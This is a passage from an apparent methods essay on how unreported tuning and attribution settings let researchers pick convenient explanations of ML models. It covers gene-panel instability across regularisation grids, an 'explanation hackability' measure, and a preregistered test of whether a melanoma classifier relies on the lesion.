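The survey's own example for integrated gradients shows how easily a choice can go unreported. It specifies 200 steps and a baseline blurred by 30 pixels, and reports that the map passed a randomisation test. Under R2, it identifies the features as pixels but omits whether the scores are signed. Adebayo and colleagues found that the test's result for integrated gradients depends on this choice.

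Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they claim that their map is the only correct one. This leaves out researchers who try six baselines, keep the one with the best-looking map, and report that baseline accurately. The checklist doesn't require them to report the other five.

An eleventh item should therefore be a list of every setting under which somebody looked at a map, with the reason for the final choice. Some papers already come close. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports the ranges it searched for competing methods and the final values. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a network treats two items as similar or different, reports how it explored its settings and describes the maps at some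 values as noisy patches that "don't reflect salient image parts". Readers can see that plausibility influenced the choice and discount the maps accordingly. Such a list depends on researchers' honesty and memory, so it works best when software records every map automatically.

### The tuning grid that chose the genes

Full disclosure of the attribution settings can still miss the choice that mattered. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, trained 10,000 models to tell tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. All of them were logistic regressions, which give each gene a weight and add up the results. Training minimises

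½ · Σ wⱼ² + C · (total prediction error)

where wⱼ is the weight of gene j. A small C penalises large weights strongly. Bensmail divided the patients into training and test groups in 100 different ways, and for each division trained a model at 100 values of C, from 0.001 to 1,000.

Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between models with strong and weak penalties, but the two groups ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised ones.

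One possible reason is that the activity of many genes rises and falls together. If two genes are always equally active, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. But the squared weights add up to 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so a strong penalty favours sharing the weight. An artificial test showed that such redundancy can produce the effect, but Bensmail does not claim to have shown that it does in the real data.

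Biologists often train models over a grid of C values, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this with ten values of C on ten divisions each. HMGCS2 appeared in none of their 50 reports. Bensmail then moved the centre of the grid:

| Centre of the grid | C of the model closest to the report | Genes specific to the strongest penalties that were reported | Genes specific to weak penalties that were reported |
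|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% of 11 | 0% of 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated researchers, the centre of the grid and the C of the model closest to the report had a rank correlation of 0.92. With the grid centred at 0.316, a report shared 41 of its 50 genes with its closest model, but for 43 of the 50 researchers, the report combined genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any of the 100 models they had averaged. The published list would then not describe any model whose accuracy had been measured.

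The choice would also affect later experiments. Suppose researchers leave out 25 genes that all the models favour and test the next ten in the laboratory. Shortlists from grids centred at 0.01 and 10 share only 2.4 genes on average, although the models' average accuracies differ by 0.06 percentage points.

Reporting only the genes that recur across models did not solve the problem. With LIME explanations and a threshold of 70% of the models, the list shrank to 24 genes. A single model contained all 24, but the list included none of the 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties.

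Bensmail also rebuilt a published study that predicted tumours' resistance to radiation, and retrained its model on 20 different samples of the 915 tumours. The closest model's list shared only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene in the averaged list appeared in all 20 models' lists. The disagreement came from differences between the models rather than between the patients. Explaining one model on two separate groups of 40 patients gave top-50 lists with an overlap of 0.89, while explaining two models on the same 40 patients gave an overlap of only 0.11.

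The study has limits. Its researchers are simulated, its grid results concern one simple kind of model, and Bensmail has filed patent applications on the analysis framework. Gradient-boosted trees on the same data gave nearly the same explanation whatever the random seed, so the problem doesn't affect every kind of training equally. The results also don't show which genes matter biologically. But for the logistic regressions, SHAP gives a fixed explanation of each model, so differences between explanations can only come from training. Two reports could list different genes but have identical entries for every attribution setting, and R1 covers the training data but not the tuning grid.

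### Explanation hackability

Software that builds models automatically makes this easier to exploit, because it trains many models of similar accuracy. A user can then pick one for its explanation, a practice known as x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a measure of the risk, "explanation hackability". They take all the models within a chosen distance of the best accuracy score and find the feature that most often ranks among the top k:

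hackability = 1 − (share of these models that rank this feature in their top k)

If 20 models qualify and the most consistent feature ranks in the top three for 12 of them, the hackability is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4.

They compared two tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. When the permitted loss of accuracy was small, AutoGluon's hackability was close to zero on most datasets. H2O's was much higher and varied more. They conclude that H2O's users run a considerably higher risk. That may be right, but they measured importance in the same way for all of AutoGluon's models and in different ways for different kinds of H2O model. Some of the disagreement among H2O's models may therefore come from the differences in measurement.

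The measure can also understate the risk, although Woźnica and colleagues write that at zero "no narrative manipulation is possible". Suppose all 20 models of loan applications rank income in their top three, and only ten of them rank postcode there. The hackability is zero, but a bank can still choose a model whose top three leaves out postcode. A value of 1 is impossible because each model has to put some features in its top k. With ten features and a top three, the maximum is 0.7.

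The kind of model can also affect the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP explanations from models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. Agreement was much lower between tree-based and linear models than between models of the same kind. A useful record therefore includes every model the researchers trained, its tuning grid, and whether they chose the final model before or after seeing its explanations.

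### A protocol for "this classifier looks at the lesion"

Suppose a hospital's network labels skin photographs as "melanoma" (a skin cancer) or "benign", and its developers want to claim that it relies on the lesion. Before computing any heatmaps, they could publish the following plan. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the network says "melanoma", its score depends more on the lesion than on everything around it |
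| Model | The network with the best validation accuracy, with a list of all the networks trained and their tuning grid |
| Images | 200 photographs for choosing settings and 400 labelled "melanoma" by the network for reporting, from different patients. Doctors outline each lesion, which covers at most a quarter of the picture |
| Range of settings | Integrated gradients with four baselines, SmoothGrad with four noise levels, LRP with four rules |
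| Measure for the maps | Share of the absolute scores that falls inside the outline |
| Controls | Two networks with planted cues and one untrained network |
| Direct test | Cover the lesion, then cover everything else instead, and compare how far the score falls |

The developers use the planted cues to decide which of the 12 settings to keep. They give photographs random labels and add a small ink mark to those labelled "melanoma". They train one network with the mark in a corner and another with it inside the lesion, then confirm that neither does better than guessing on new photographs without the mark. A setting stays in the range only if it gives most of the score to the corner for the first network and to the lesion for the second. This excludes settings that highlight the lesion whatever the network does. The developers use the setting that does best as the main one and report results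 for all the others that passed.

The direct test can refute the claim. The test succeeds on a photograph if covering the lesion lowers the melanoma score more than covering the surroundings does. The surroundings have at least three times the lesion's area, which makes the test harder to pass. The developers run it with two replacements for the covered area, average skin colour and blur, and require success on 80% of photographs. Allowing for chance with a 95% confidence interval, 335 or more successes out of 400 support the claim, 303 or fewer refute it, and anything in between leaves it undecided. The claim needs support under both replacements and is rejected if the test refutes it under either one, however good the heatmaps look.

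Under a separate criterion for the maps, the main setting has to put at least half of the score on the lesion, and at least 0.1 more than it does for the untrained network. If the trained network's maps put 0.72 of the score there and the untrained network's maps put 0.66 there because lesions have sharp edges, the difference is only 0.06 and the maps fail. The developers could still base their claim on the direct test if it succeeded on 352 photographs with both replacements, but they couldn't cite the heatmaps as evidence.

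The researchers should write in advance the sentence they will report for each possible outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* did this for its experiments and used the wording for failure when all three of its early tests failed. The plan covers one network, so the researchers would need to repeat it on models from across the tuning grid to make a claim about networks of this kind. Even a full success wouldn't show that the network uses the same features of the lesion as a doctor would.

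### Objections

With 12 settings, the plan requires 4,800 maps for the planted networks and 9,600 for the trained and untrained networks. At 100 gradient computations per map and 100 computations per second, that takes four hours. Outlining 600 lesions would probably take longer. Software can handle some of the paperwork. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program won't start an experiment unless the plan matches the published version exactly. An engineer who only wants ideas about one misclassified photograph doesn't need such a plan, because the next experiment will test those ideas.

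A more serious concern is that allowing only planned analyses would discourage exploration. Nobody planned to find the copyright tag in the horse photographs, for example. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, even psychologists debate whether preregistration suits the development of new methods. But researchers can still explore under a plan if they label the results exploratory. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that a language model would state higher confidence after misleading persuasion. It fell instead, so the paper reports the failed prediction and labels nearly all its other results exploratory. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes plans for qualitative work as documents that researchers keep updating. With heatmaps, researchers can explore the tuning images freely and test what they find on the remaining images.

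Deciding which settings are defensible is harder. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that there is no "correct" multiverse, that poorly justified options can hide a real effect, and that AI-built multiverses could make it easier to pick a desired result. *Explanation Multiplicity* included only settings from published implementations, which stops an author from inventing convenient ones. For heatmaps, this rule would still admit settings that people chose partly by eye, because black baselines, 10–20% noise and α1β0 are all published. Screening settings on planted cues is better, though somebody still has to choose the cues. Researchers who disagree about the range of settings can at least see from a full set of results whether their disagreement affects the conclusion.

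Sometimes a picture only needs to be readable, as in a lecture or a diagram of something other tests have already established. Sarpong and Commey say that pixel-level maps usually need smoothing or grouping before people can read them. Choosing a setting by eye is reasonable for such pictures, as long as the caption calls the picture an illustration and says how the author chose the setting. If the picture must also serve as evidence, the author can fix the scores first and then change only the display, for example by capping the brightest 1% of pixels.
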